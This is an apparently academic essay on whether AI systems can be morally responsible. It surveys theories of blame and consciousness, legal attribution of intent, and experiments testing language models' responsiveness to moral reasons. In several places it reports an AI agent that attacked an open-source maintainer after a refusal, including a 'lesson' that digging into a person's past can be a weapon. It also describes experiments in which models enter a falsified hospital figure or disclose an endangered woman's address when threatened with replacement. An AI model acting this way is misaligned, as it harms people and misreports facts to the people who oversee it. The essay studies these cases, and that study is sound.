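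Facts also matter in Wallace's theory, which Choice's *Review Of "Responsibility And The Moral Sentiments" By R. J. Wallace* (1995) summarises as the view that it is fair to hold people responsible provided they can grasp moral reasons and control their conduct accordingly. This condition is close to reasons-responsiveness, so his theory calls for much the same tests as the view that responsibility depends on capacities.

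A defender of the practice-based view can accept all this and reply that the view still gets the order of explanation right. Evidence can show whether someone is able to grasp moral reasons, but we know that this ability matters only because we have thought about what we demand of people when we blame them and when that demand is fair. This reply seems correct, but it makes the view less distinctive than it first appears, at least in Wallace's version. Wallace and someone who bases responsibility on capacities could run the same experiments on MJ Rathbun and agree about what the results implied.

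They would disagree with someone who thinks that being responsible consists only in being granted that standing. On that view, responsibility is like a driving licence, which a teenager who drives perfectly on her uncle's farm still lacks until an official passes her. An AI system with every relevant capacity would not be responsible until people granted it that standing, and they would be making no mistake if they never did. But a community that refused to regard some of its adult members as responsible would be mistaken about them, which was also a problem for Korsgaard's practical stance. Responsibility is therefore more like being able to drive than having a licence, although people can reasonably disagree about how well someone has to drive.

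Treating someone as responsible can also help to make them responsible. Gogoshin describes a group of theories, including Victoria McGeer's, on which responding to moral reasons is a social skill that people learn and maintain through other people's praise and blame. On these theories, a child whom nobody ever held to account might never become accountable. If AI systems learned in this way, granting them a little standing early could help them earn it. Developers do train models on human feedback, but angry comments on a blog don't alter a model's weights unless someone later uses them for training. A language model can also learn from a numerical score that expresses no resentment.

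### The price of granting standing

Philosophers have suggested many purposes for blame, and Gogoshin surveys them to see what would be lost if AI systems took over some human roles. Blame may deter wrongdoing, tell the wrongdoer that others demand reasonable regard, inspire remorse, protest against the attitude behind an act, or adjust a damaged relationship. Blame could still serve a few of these purposes when the target is a machine. In a public account, Shambaugh protested against the attack and let other maintainers know that they need not put up with one, whatever had written it. It is less clear that blame could inspire remorse in a machine, and rewriting the agent's instructions or switching it off is likely to prevent further attacks better than reproaching it. Gogoshin argues that what we should care about in these practices does not depend on blame, and that AI systems pose no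 special threat to it.

The main drawback of this view is that people may use the machine's standing to escape their own responsibility. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call an arrangement in which responsibility is lost this way an ethics sink. Officials already carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules, because their superiors, and ultimately an elected politician, are expected to answer for those rules. Suppose a benefits office cuts off a disabled man's payments on the advice of an AI system. The caseworker says that the system decided, the manager says that the supplier built it, and the system generates a statement accepting full responsibility. The man has no one to hold to account, even though nobody has lied.

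Schmitz and Bryson deny that AI makes ethics sinks inevitable. They blame the design of the technology and of the institution that uses it. They recommend that public bodies keep clear human lines of accountability, make sure that staff can check whether an AI system is working correctly, and introduce AI only where it does not damage the body's legitimacy or its long-term care of public institutions. An AI system would then have about the same status as the office's forms and procedures, which shape decisions but never take the blame for them. They also argue that accountability requires a guaranteed responsiveness to penalties. People dislike prison and demotion because they value their time, their rank and their income, and an institution can rely on this. It has no comparable hold on a program. (Whether a penalty could ever matter to an AI system depends partly on whether it can experience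 anything.)

This is a good reason for a public office not to treat its software as a responsible party. It does not prove that blaming a machine always lets people off, since we can blame a hired killer and still blame his client. Researchers could test how far blame shifts by telling some participants that an AI system has accepted responsibility and seeing whether they judge its operator more leniently. Even if they did, Darwall's point would apply. The danger of ethics sinks is a reason not to blame machines, but a machine could still be blameworthy.

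A person can also take responsibility without anyone granting standing to a machine. Gogoshin discusses Elinor Mason's suggestion that people can voluntarily take responsibility for some things they did not fully control, and have reason to do so if they value their relationships. MJ Rathbun's operator could have done something like this by coming forward under a real name, apologising and removing the essay. Mason limits the idea to a person's own actions, so it would have to be extended somewhat to cover an agent's essay. But such an apology would have given Shambaugh more than the agent's did, because he would have known who was making it.

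### Legal intent without legal status

Some legal claims depend on intention. The law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, think the law can handle such claims about AI systems without asking whether the systems can intend things or making them legal persons. According to Mondaq's summary of their white paper, they separate status, which concerns who counts as a legal person, from attribution, which concerns how the law assigns intent and responsibility. Governance, which covers liability, regulation and insurance, is a further matter. Courts have long attributed intentions without directly examining a mind. They infer a defendant's intent from conduct, hold people to the objective meaning of a contract, and attribute employees' knowledge to a corporation, which has no mind.

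Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors when deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a given legal purpose:

Autonomy and initiative: how far the system went beyond what a human directed.

Goal persistence: whether it kept pursuing an objective in the face of obstacles.

Inducement of reliance: whether its design encouraged people to trust it or become emotionally attached.

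Opacity: whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did.

Deployment context: for example, whether it worked in a high-risk setting or with vulnerable people.

No court has adopted these as a test. On the operator's account, MJ Rathbun would score highly on the first two, since nobody had told it to attack Shambaugh and it responded to a refusal by trying another route. A court that accepted this could treat the attack as intentional and attribute it to the operator. As Gervais and Nay write, "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." The more independently the agent acted, the stronger the case for attributing to the operator an intention the operator may never have had. That may be acceptable for deciding who pays, but it would be unfair as a moral judgment, because the operator would deserve blame for carelessness and not for malice.

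Courts and legislators have begun to act along these lines. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about the death of a 14-year-old who had used a companion chatbot, a federal court in Florida let several claims proceed without deciding whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person. A California law signed in October 2025, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault, so MJ Rathbun's operator would not automatically lose under such a law.

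## Whether responsibility requires consciousness

A court can decide who pays for harm caused by a chatbot without asking whether the chatbot is conscious, but many philosophers think that whether the chatbot is to blame depends on whether it is conscious. They mean phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. If MJ Rathbun has no experiences, it felt no grievance when it attacked Shambaugh and no regret when it apologised. Some philosophers think that alone would make blaming it a mistake. Others think feelings don't matter if the agent understood what it was doing.

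### Pride and shame

Himma defended the first view in 2009 in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*. He says philosophers generally hold that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. To choose freely, he says, an agent must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour, unlike a man whom someone has injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. To know right from wrong, it needs concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", and it must grasp basic principles, for example that it is wrong to hurt people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must also notice which facts make a principle relevant and apply the principle correctly in plain cases.

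Himma admits that this account does not mention consciousness, but he thinks both capacities require it. He argues that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel states like pride and shame. If he is right, an AI system can be a moral agent only if it can be conscious.

This explains why scolding a printer is pointless, but it may not explain why the printer is not responsible. People still blame dead tyrants, who can no longer feel shame. Himma could answer that the tyrant could feel shame when he gave his orders. That is sensible, but it means that blame can be fitting even when it has no effect on its target. Himma then needs another reason why the capacity for shame matters. Perhaps a being that never had such feelings could not really understand that it was doing wrong.

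### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues for something close to this. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that works and behaves exactly like a human but experiences nothing. A moral zombie might give to charity or betray a friend without feeling any pleasure or guilt. Véliz thinks we can imagine such a creature but cannot coherently regard it as a moral agent. She considers algorithms partial zombies because they make some decisions people used to make, such as whom to hire, but feel nothing. She concedes that she cannot prove algorithms feel nothing, just as she cannot prove that rocks feel nothing.

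Véliz requires sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. People do not need to have felt every kind of pain, and someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But Véliz thinks they need some experience of pleasure and pain to imagine what their actions would do to others and to care about the result. She follows Hume in holding that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. For an AI that feels nothing, she writes, values would be items on a list, perhaps ranked by a number. (Schönecker's claim that human beings must feel the moral law's authority is a Kantian relative of this argument.)

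Some of her evidence is out of date. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that a program that targets vulnerable people with advertisements for worthless colleges cannot decide to quit. But language models often change course when a user gives them a reason. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, complains that they give in too easily, often abandoning a correct answer because a user challenged it. This gives good reason to doubt that they weigh reasons well, but researchers can study this weakness without knowing whether the models feel anything.

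A true moral zombie would not have these limitations, so Véliz has to explain why behaving exactly like a moral agent is not enough. She argues that engineers may never build such a system, because morality does not reduce to rules. For example, a rule against making people cry would stop a program from vaccinating children. She also argues that people who build and use algorithms will escape blame if we treat the algorithms as moral agents. She may be right on both points, but neither shows that a zombie would not be responsible. By definition, it would handle the vaccination as well as a person would, and we could hold it responsible while also blaming its makers.

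Véliz's case therefore depends on the claim that understanding requires feeling, and the example of the foot supports this less well than it seems to. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain. If one of them moves off your foot because you say it hurts, she is surely responding to your reason, although she knows about pain only from other people. Véliz can reply that this woman has felt fear and grief, and that this is enough for her to understand your pain. But then Véliz must explain why having felt grief would help someone understand the pain of a crushed foot, while knowing in detail what pain does to people and how badly they want it to stop would not.

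### Punishing what cannot suffer

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a similar conclusion by considering punishment. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. He argues that if the aircraft is truly autonomous, neither its programmers nor its commander controlled the decision, so he asks whether anyone could put the machine itself on trial.

Sparrow thinks that holding someone responsible means regarding them as an appropriate target of praise or blame, and consequently of reward or punishment. A machine can therefore be responsible only if we can at least conceive of punishing it. An army could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow assumes that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered. He also requires that people find its suffering morally compelling. For example, a victim's grieving relative would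 not be satisfied to hear that the machine had friction in its gears or could not go online to play chess. If the machine later turned out to be innocent, people would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it compensation.

A machine that met this standard would be a moral patient as well as a moral agent. Sparrow points out that this would defeat the purpose of building it. Armies want robots so that fewer soldiers die, but a robot that could be held responsible for a war crime would itself be a soldier whose death mattered. He does not believe machines will ever meet the standard. He also does not think suffering is sufficient for responsibility, since child soldiers can suffer but do not fully understand what they are doing.

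One objection is that deserving punishment is different from being able to receive it, just as a bankrupt man still owes debts he cannot pay. Sparrow could reply that the bankrupt might have money later, whereas a machine that cannot suffer cannot deserve punishment at all. This reply seems right if punishment has to involve suffering and if everyone who deserves blame could in principle deserve punishment. The second assumption is doubtful, because a woman can blame her brother for forgetting their mother's birthday without thinking that anybody should punish him.

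Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, questions whether a robot has to suffer to be blameworthy. He describes a state he calls "machine guilt", in which a robot represents what it did as wrong and how serious the wrong was, and as a result changes how it evaluates similar actions in future. Human guilt also corrects behaviour in this way and is painful, but Cogley thinks a robot could have the correction without the pain. He expects that any robot able to work well among people would need something like machine guilt, because people rely on criticism to learn how to act in unfamiliar situations. He argues that such a robot could be blameworthy within the area it was built for.

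MJ Rathbun's list of lessons learned was a poor example of machine guilt, because one of the lessons was that research into someone's past can be a weapon. Its apology was a better example, but nobody has shown that apologising changed how it evaluated attacks.

Cogley holds that whether we should punish a blameworthy robot depends on why we punish people. Punishing a robot with machine guilt might make sense if the purpose is to reform offenders, but punishing a robot that feels nothing is impossible if the purpose is to make wrongdoers suffer because they deserve to. Sparrow's argument is therefore most convincing about the strongest form of accountability, in which a wrongdoer deserves to suffer. It is less convincing against the weaker claim that the aircraft acted wrongly, knew it, and should answer for it.

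### Semler's robot

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) asks whether a robot could be a moral agent if its engineers could give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She thinks the robot would need access consciousness, which means only that information in one part of a system is available for use in others, such as memory and reasoning. A philosophical zombie would have access consciousness. Semler then argues that the robot could have four capacities that moral agency requires.

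The first is action. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler argues that these states need not feel like anything. Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding this belief doesn't feel like anything to her. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. Intentions are more like plans than sensations.

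The obvious reply is that Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious people, and perhaps an unfelt state is a belief only if it belongs to a mind that can also have felt states. Semler points out that none of the most popular theories of belief requires this. They define a belief by what it represents, by its causes and effects, or by the patterns of behaviour it explains. She is right about the theories, but someone who thinks meaning itself depends on experience will reject all of them.

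Moral agents also need moral concepts, such as wrongness and equality. For Semler, having a concept roughly means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. Pain is her hardest case, since the robot would not know what it feels like. But the robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

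Raffaele Rodogno disagrees, and compares moral concepts to colours. He imagines a blind woman with a device that tells her the frequency of light from whatever she touches. She can learn a lot about colours, but she cannot fully grasp why some are calming, because that depends on how they look. Similarly, Rodogno thinks, nobody can use the concept of wrongness properly without mastering emotions such as guilt. Semler answers that the blind woman still has the concept of red and can learn that blue calms people. Her answer seems stronger. Using the concept of wrongness may require knowing when guilt is appropriate, but a being could know this without ever feeling guilty, just as a tone-deaf stage manager can know when the sad music should start.

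Semler divides the third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons, into three parts. An agent must notice morally relevant facts, treat them as reasons, and be able to change its decisions because of them. Aleks can take a quick way home that will injure a bystander or a slow way that will hurt nobody. He has to notice the danger to the bystander, count it against the quick route, and let it change where he goes. Semler thinks none of these steps requires experience. For instance, the robot could detect pain from its known signs in the nervous system, or somebody could tell it about the bystander.

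Véliz replies that an agent can respond to reasons only if it can feel their pull. Semler accepts that feelings often guide people, but thinks Véliz is wrong to treat them as necessary. People sometimes do the right thing against their feelings. If we discovered that feelings had played no part in a woman's long series of careful moral decisions, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. Semler adds that the robot could have desires about other people's welfare, and might even have more of these than selfish desires, since it would get no pleasure from serving itself.

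A robot that wants others to do well has a motive to act even if it feels nothing. It would give up its own projects to help a stranger and keep looking for ways to help after its first attempt failed. Anyone who thinks this is not really caring because the robot has no feelings, and that only a being that cares can be responsible, needs to explain what the missing feeling adds besides the feeling itself.

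The last capacity is moral understanding. It requires more than responding to reasons, because someone could respond correctly by following a rule book. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. None of these abilities obviously requires conscious experience.

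Elisa Aaltola objects that understanding also requires affective empathy, the ability to share what others feel. She argues that psychopaths go wrong morally because they have little of it, even though they are good at working out what others feel. Autistic people, whom she describes as having the opposite profile, are in her view moral agents. Semler suggests that psychopaths may just be bad moral agents, or may fail because of poor self-control rather than a lack of empathy. Semler also argues that first-hand experience is less important than it seems. A person with depression could fairly complain if a friend claimed to understand depression from having been sad. People also know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although they have no idea what its suffering is like.

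Everyone in these examples is conscious, however. Véliz claimed only that we need some experience of pleasure and pain to understand an experience, not that we need to share it. Semler admits that her argument is partly speculative here, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She thinks she has at least shifted the burden of proof, so that defenders of the requirement must explain what that minimal experience contributes.

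That seems fair for three of the four capacities, which people can describe fairly fully without mentioning experience. For understanding, it is less clear who has the burden of proof. All the beings that everyone agrees are moral agents are conscious, so observing them cannot show whether their understanding depends on their feelings or only accompanies them. Semler concedes that she will not convince people who, like Strawson, put emotions at the centre of responsibility. If blame aims partly to make wrongdoers feel remorse, her robot could be answerable for its actions and still be an odd target for that kind of blame.

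### When an AI system's ethics are its own

Another way to avoid the problem is to ask what best explains a system's conduct. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) proposes that a system has its own ethics, rather than merely following its designers', if it can derive moral principles for itself, intend to act on them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Like Semler's capacities, these conditions do not mention experience.

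Lu illustrates the idea with board games. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers attributed its success to its enormous searches and the rules people had given it for evaluating positions, not to insight. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that later beat the best human players at Go, found strategies that professionals began to study and copy. Lu thinks it is hard to explain this without crediting AlphaGo with some understanding of the game. Similarly, if a system handled new moral problems in original ways that people could learn from, and nothing its designers had put in could explain this, the best explanation might be that its morality was its own. Lu does not think any current language model has reached this point.

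The AlphaGo analogy supports a claim about skill better than one about ownership of values. AlphaGo's designers gave it the goal of winning, and it improved because training rewarded moves that led to wins. Lu denies that a military drone shows moral reflection when it learns from rewards to avoid killing medics, because it is only learning to earn points. It is hard to see why AlphaGo should be a better model than the drone of a system with its own values. Go also has clear winners and losers, so observers could tell that AlphaGo's strange moves were good ones. If a machine reached a strange moral conclusion, people would have to decide for themselves whether it was an insight or a mistake.

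Lu considers the objection that a zombie, which reasons without experiencing anything, could pass this test, and replies that scientists routinely accept the best explanation of what they observe without ruling out every possible imitation. This is a good reply to doubts about whether the system really has the capacities. But the zombie really does reason, and the objection is that reasoning without experience would not make it responsible. Lu accepts that this dispute "cannot be settled by empirical observation alone" and leaves it open. On Lu's account, whether a system with its own ethics is also a moral agent depends on the correct moral theory. It may be one if the right functional capacities are enough for autonomy, but probably not if autonomy also requires a felt sense of freedom.

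### Two uncertainties

People often say that since nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious, nobody knows whether they can be responsible. This runs together two uncertainties. One is whether a particular system is conscious. The other is whether responsibility requires consciousness, which is a question about the criterion. There are four combinations of answers:

| | Responsibility requires consciousness | Responsibility does not require consciousness |
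|---|---|---|
| The system is conscious | It may be responsible, if it meets the other conditions | It may be responsible, but not because it is conscious |
| The system is not conscious | It is exempt, whatever else it can do | It may be responsible, if it meets the other conditions |

A lack of consciousness exempts the system in only one of the four cases. Let p be the probability that the system is conscious and q the probability that responsibility requires consciousness. If the two are independent, the probability that the system is exempt for this reason is

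q × (1 − p)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is conscious and a 60% chance that responsibility requires consciousness. She should put the probability that the system is exempt from responsibility because it lacks consciousness at 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. If new research convinced her that the system was conscious, the figure would fall to zero, but if it convinced her that the system was not, the figure would rise only to 60%. To become more confident than that, she would need a better moral argument that responsibility requires consciousness.

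Whether new evidence could end a dispute therefore depends on who is having it. Two followers of Véliz who disagree about whether a robot can feel pain could in principle settle the matter by studying the robot. Two followers of Semler do not need to settle it and can test the robot's other capacities instead. If a follower of Véliz argues with a follower of Semler, proof that the robot felt nothing would not change their disagreement. Proof that it was sentient would remove their disagreement about the robot, but they would still disagree about zombies.

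Rousse describes a system that is responsible but not conscious as a moral agent that is not a moral patient, assuming that only beings with experiences can be wronged. People could blame such a system unfairly without wronging it. This would make it a convenient scapegoat, and a company might prefer it to a human employee for that reason. Semler's theory allows for such a system, but Sparrow's does not, because he thinks anything we can hold responsible must also be able to suffer.

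Defenders of the requirement also have something more specific in mind than consciousness. Himma requires a being that can feel pride and shame, Véliz one that can feel pleasure and pain, and Sparrow one whose suffering would move us. A system that saw colours but never minded anything that happened to it would be conscious but would meet none of these requirements. Experience alone would not be enough for responsibility either. Rousse gives the example of a cat that hears a tin opener and expects food. The cat has experiences, but it cannot ask whether its expectation is justified, and nobody holds it to account.

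Scientists in 2026 disagree more about future AI systems than about present ones. Rousse, citing work by Patrick Butlin, Jonathan Birch and others, considers it highly unlikely that today's language models have the kind of unified experience that leading theories associate with consciousness. Whether later systems could have it depends largely on computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Ned Block and Anil Seth have recently given reasons to doubt this view and to think that experience may require a living body. If Rousse is right about current models, better science will probably confirm that they aren't conscious, which Véliz already believes and Semler can readily accept. Waiting for that science is therefore unlikely to settle whether a system like MJ Rathbun can be to blame.

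## What a system's behaviour can show

Followers of Véliz and followers of Semler disagree about whether a being without feelings could be responsible, but both can study how a system behaves when someone gives it a moral reason. Reasons-responsiveness is the criterion best suited to such study. It concerns what an agent would do if the reasons were different, and a researcher can run a program again with different reasons, which nobody can do with a human defendant.

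### Matched situations

Suppose a letting agency uses a language model to answer its email, and a man writes to ask for his sister's new address. A researcher tests two versions of this situation that differ only in what the agency has on file about why the sister moved. In one, she moved to get away from her brother, and in the other, she moved to be nearer to him. Because a model's output varies, the researcher runs each version many times and counts how often the model declines to send the address. In separate runs, the researcher asks the model which facts in the file matter to the request. Its answers show whether it recognises the reason to withhold the address (receptivity), and comparing the refusal counts shows whether it acts on that reason (reactivity).

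The researcher can then add pressure. The numbers in this table are invented, and each percentage stands for 200 runs.

| Pressure on the model | Declines when the sister moved to get away | Declines when she moved to be nearer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 12% | 80 points |
| The manager wants every email answered within the hour | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| The manager also threatens to replace any system that leaves a request unanswered | 34% | 10% | 24 points |

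The gap matters more than the number of refusals, since a model that refused every request would keep the sister safe without responding to her reason for moving. If d₁ and d₂ are the two rates of refusal and n is the number of runs behind each, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about

1.96 × √[(d₁(1 − d₁) + d₂(1 − d₂)) / n]

For the bottom row this is about 8 points, so the gap is probably between 16 and 32 points and is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance. Suppose also that the model mentioned the danger in 97% of the separate runs, even with the threat in place. It would then have noticed the reason nearly every time but usually failed to act on it under the threat.

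All of these would be findings about one model in one situation, but none of them would establish how large a gap is large enough. The model easily meets Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for reactivity, so a lack of reactivity would not excuse it for giving in to the threat in 66% of runs. Fleig-Goldstein would ask whether the model could reasonably have overcome the threat, which cannot be determined from the fact that it resisted in 34% of runs. The researcher might put human clerks through the same situation and find that they decline 55% of the time. She would then have a benchmark, but she would still have to decide whether doing as well as an average clerk is good enough when somebody's safety is at stake.

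A small gap between the two versions may also reflect indifference. A callous clerk who understood the danger might send the address in both, and people would blame him because he could have refused. The researcher can check for this by giving the model a different reason to refuse, such as telling it that a police officer will read its reply. If it now declines, it was able to decline all along, and its earlier conduct looks like indifference. If no reason changes what it does, it looks more like a printer, which can't respond to reasons at all.

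### When the wording decides

A gap between a model's answers shows responsiveness to a reason only if the model is responding to the reason itself rather than to its wording. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about what models judge to be right were untenable.

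Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. In the first study, 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. The models were more altruistic than people in the group problems, but had a stronger preference for doing nothing in the dilemmas. The second study reworded the dilemmas so that the same choice was sometimes a "yes" and sometimes a "no". Most models tended to answer "no" under either wording, but people did not. A model with this bias might tell a nurse that she should not report a colleague and then, if the question were reworded, that she should not keep quiet about him. A third study found both the preference for doing nothing and the bias towards "no" in everyday problems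 from a Reddit forum.

The preference for inaction is weak evidence against responsiveness, because many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. The bias towards "no" is stronger evidence, because nobody thinks the form of a question is a moral reason. This bias may come from fine-tuning. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a final study in which a version of Llama 3.1 that developers had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, while the version without fine-tuning showed neither.

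*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine newer models, varying the moral reason and the wording separately. In one of its three simulated jobs, the model is a support agent whose employer wants it to sell upgrades. A confused elderly customer has already turned one down because of the cost. The price rises in five steps from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Each step has five paraphrases with the same facts and figures, and each model was run 100 times on every version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest, as we would expect of a system that gives weight to the customer's interests. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed their recommendations.

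But paraphrasing alone could change a model's rate by as much as 99 points at a single step, and that largest change was also in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points somewhere in the three jobs. This resembles the erratic pattern of Fischer and Ravizza's driver with the parking fines. A model's answers can follow the moral stakes closely on average and still be nearly opposite for different wordings of the same facts. Libert and colleagues say their data could mean either that the model has a stable policy that the wording partly obscures or that it has no policy apart from its reactions to wording.

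Having the model reason before it answers has a limited effect on how consistent its moral verdicts are. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with reasoning versions built on the same base and found that reasoning did not make their verdicts meaningfully steadier when the test format changed. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), reasoning reduced the influence of irrelevant details in clear-cut cases but did not remove it.

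### Judging one way and acting another

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports an experiment on small open models that is much like the letting-agency example. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and has to record the average emergency-room wait, which was 38 minutes. The state pays a bonus if the average is below 30, and the director has said that the bonus covers three jobs, including Dana's. In one conversation, the model reads about Dana and, after reasoning, says which entry is right. In another, it plays Dana and has to answer immediately with the letter of an option. A twin scenario replaces the bonus and the jobs with mundane details. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, from the research institute Ai2, consistently judged that Dana should enter 38 minutes, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

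Reblitz-Richardson then examined the scenarios in which OLMo-3's actions were mixed or clearly contradicted its judgment. The model mostly acted against its own judgment in 19% of these, compared with 10% of their twins. Because the scenarios were selected for this inconsistency, 19% can't be used as a general rate, and the margin of error on the difference extends to zero. A finer measure, based on the probability the model gave to each option, showed a clearer effect of about 5 percentage points. Across all the scenarios, the effect of pressure was only about 2 points for OLMo-3 and 3 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Tulu 3, which Ai2 trained from the same starting weights as Meta's model, showed no detectable effect. So the later stages of training can affect whether a model acts on its own moral judgment, at least among models of this size.

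When OLMo-3 and Llama had to reason about the stakes before acting, their choices moved back towards their judgments. This may not show responsiveness to moral reasons, because reasoning also moved OLMo-3 towards following a written approval rule in scenarios where doing so would harm someone who was not present. A system that follows stated rules will seem responsive to moral reasons whenever the rules and reasons agree, so a good test has to include cases where they conflict. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, although telling OLMo-3 that it was in an internal safety evaluation barely changed its results.

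A mismatch between judgment and action is not always a lapse. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models to answer as though they were participants in a study of kidney transplants. Seven of the models were tested both with and without reasoning. Two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet. On a five-point scale, the models rated this patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43, and people in an earlier study had rated it at 4.42. When asked who should get the kidney, 67.6% of people chose the other patient. Models with reasoning did so in 9.4% of their responses, and models without it in 24.7%. The models mostly chose to decide at random.

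These figures alone don't show that the models' judgments of responsibility have no influence on what they do. The models also rated allocating the kidney by past behaviour as unfair, giving it an average unfairness score of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 from people. When a model rated the patient highly responsible and still chose at random, its written reasoning usually acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside for the sake of equal treatment, a view many people would defend. These models did what they had called fair, unlike the model that played Dana, which did what it had called wrong. A researcher who recorded only whether a judgment of responsibility led to a penalty would miss this difference.

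The same experiment included a matched test of ignorance as an excuse. In some versions, the patient had no way of finding out that the behaviour was dangerous. The models then gave much lower ratings for responsibility and fault, while people's ratings hardly changed, so the models applied the excuse more consistently than people did. This is evidence that the models can recognise when somebody else has an excuse, which is different from meeting the conditions for responsibility themselves.

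### Reasons that a model could have copied

Outside experiments, people usually find out whether someone is answerable by asking for their reasons. An online essay, *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, argues that this method may fail with language models. Until recently, only people could explain themselves in words, and they could generally be held responsible, so nobody had reason to check whether anything that could explain itself was also responsible. Developers train language models to reproduce human writing, including explanations, excuses and apologies, and then reward the answers that people like. A model would therefore probably give good reasons whether or not those reasons affected what it did.

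The argument is about how strong the evidence is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95% of adults who respond to moral reasons can give a sensible account of a choice they made, and only 5% of adults who do not respond to them can. An adult with the capacity is then 19 times as likely to give a sensible account as one without it, so hearing one should make us much more confident that the adult has the capacity. If the figures for language models are 95% and 90%, a model with the capacity is only about 1.06 times as likely to give a sensible account, and MJ Rathbun's fluent apology is almost no evidence that it has the capacity.

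In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of imitation in more than 600 answers from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas. Other language models sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of the models' answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% of people's, and the models hardly varied from one dilemma to the next. A few models gave high-minded justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call the pattern "moral ventriloquism".

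The results are weaker than the term "ventriloquism" suggests. A philosophy lecturer would probably also appeal to universal principles in all six cases, so doing so is not enough to show ventriloquism. In most of the models, the justification and the choice also broadly agreed. Using language models as judges raises a further doubt. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares having one model assess another's moral sensitivity to having students mark each other's homework.

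In a 2026 *Nature* paper with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, Haas, Bridgers and Manzin call the general difficulty the facsimile problem. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter. UAB Reporter (2026) interviewed their co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, about how to test for competence. The researchers want questions that the models cannot have seen, with relevant and irrelevant details that testers can add or remove. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. A model that had only memorised the rule against lying would tend to miss the party exception. May does not think current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

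The best reply to the imitation argument is that training on human reasons does not show that the reasons are idle. Children learn to give reasons by copying adults, and what began as copying comes to guide what they do. Predicting how a careful person would finish an argument may also require a model to keep track of which facts support which conclusion. Suppose a model imitates a decent clerk so well that it protects the sister whenever she is in danger, in situations and wordings that its training never included. Her danger is then making a difference to what the model does, which is what reasons-responsiveness requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against dismissing a capacity because a system does not achieve it in a recognisably human way. (Whether the reasons a model writes down are the ones that moved it is a question about its internal workings.)

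This reply supports evidence from conduct much better than evidence from conversation. In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, the blogger timfduffy thinks that models easily meet the requirement to take reasons into account, because they are open to persuasion and the outcome depends on the strength of the argument. If the outcome does depend on the argument's strength, that is the right kind of evidence. But a model that gave way to any insistent user would also seem open to persuasion. A researcher could distinguish responding to reasons from giving way to pressure by having the user press equally hard with a good argument and a bad one.

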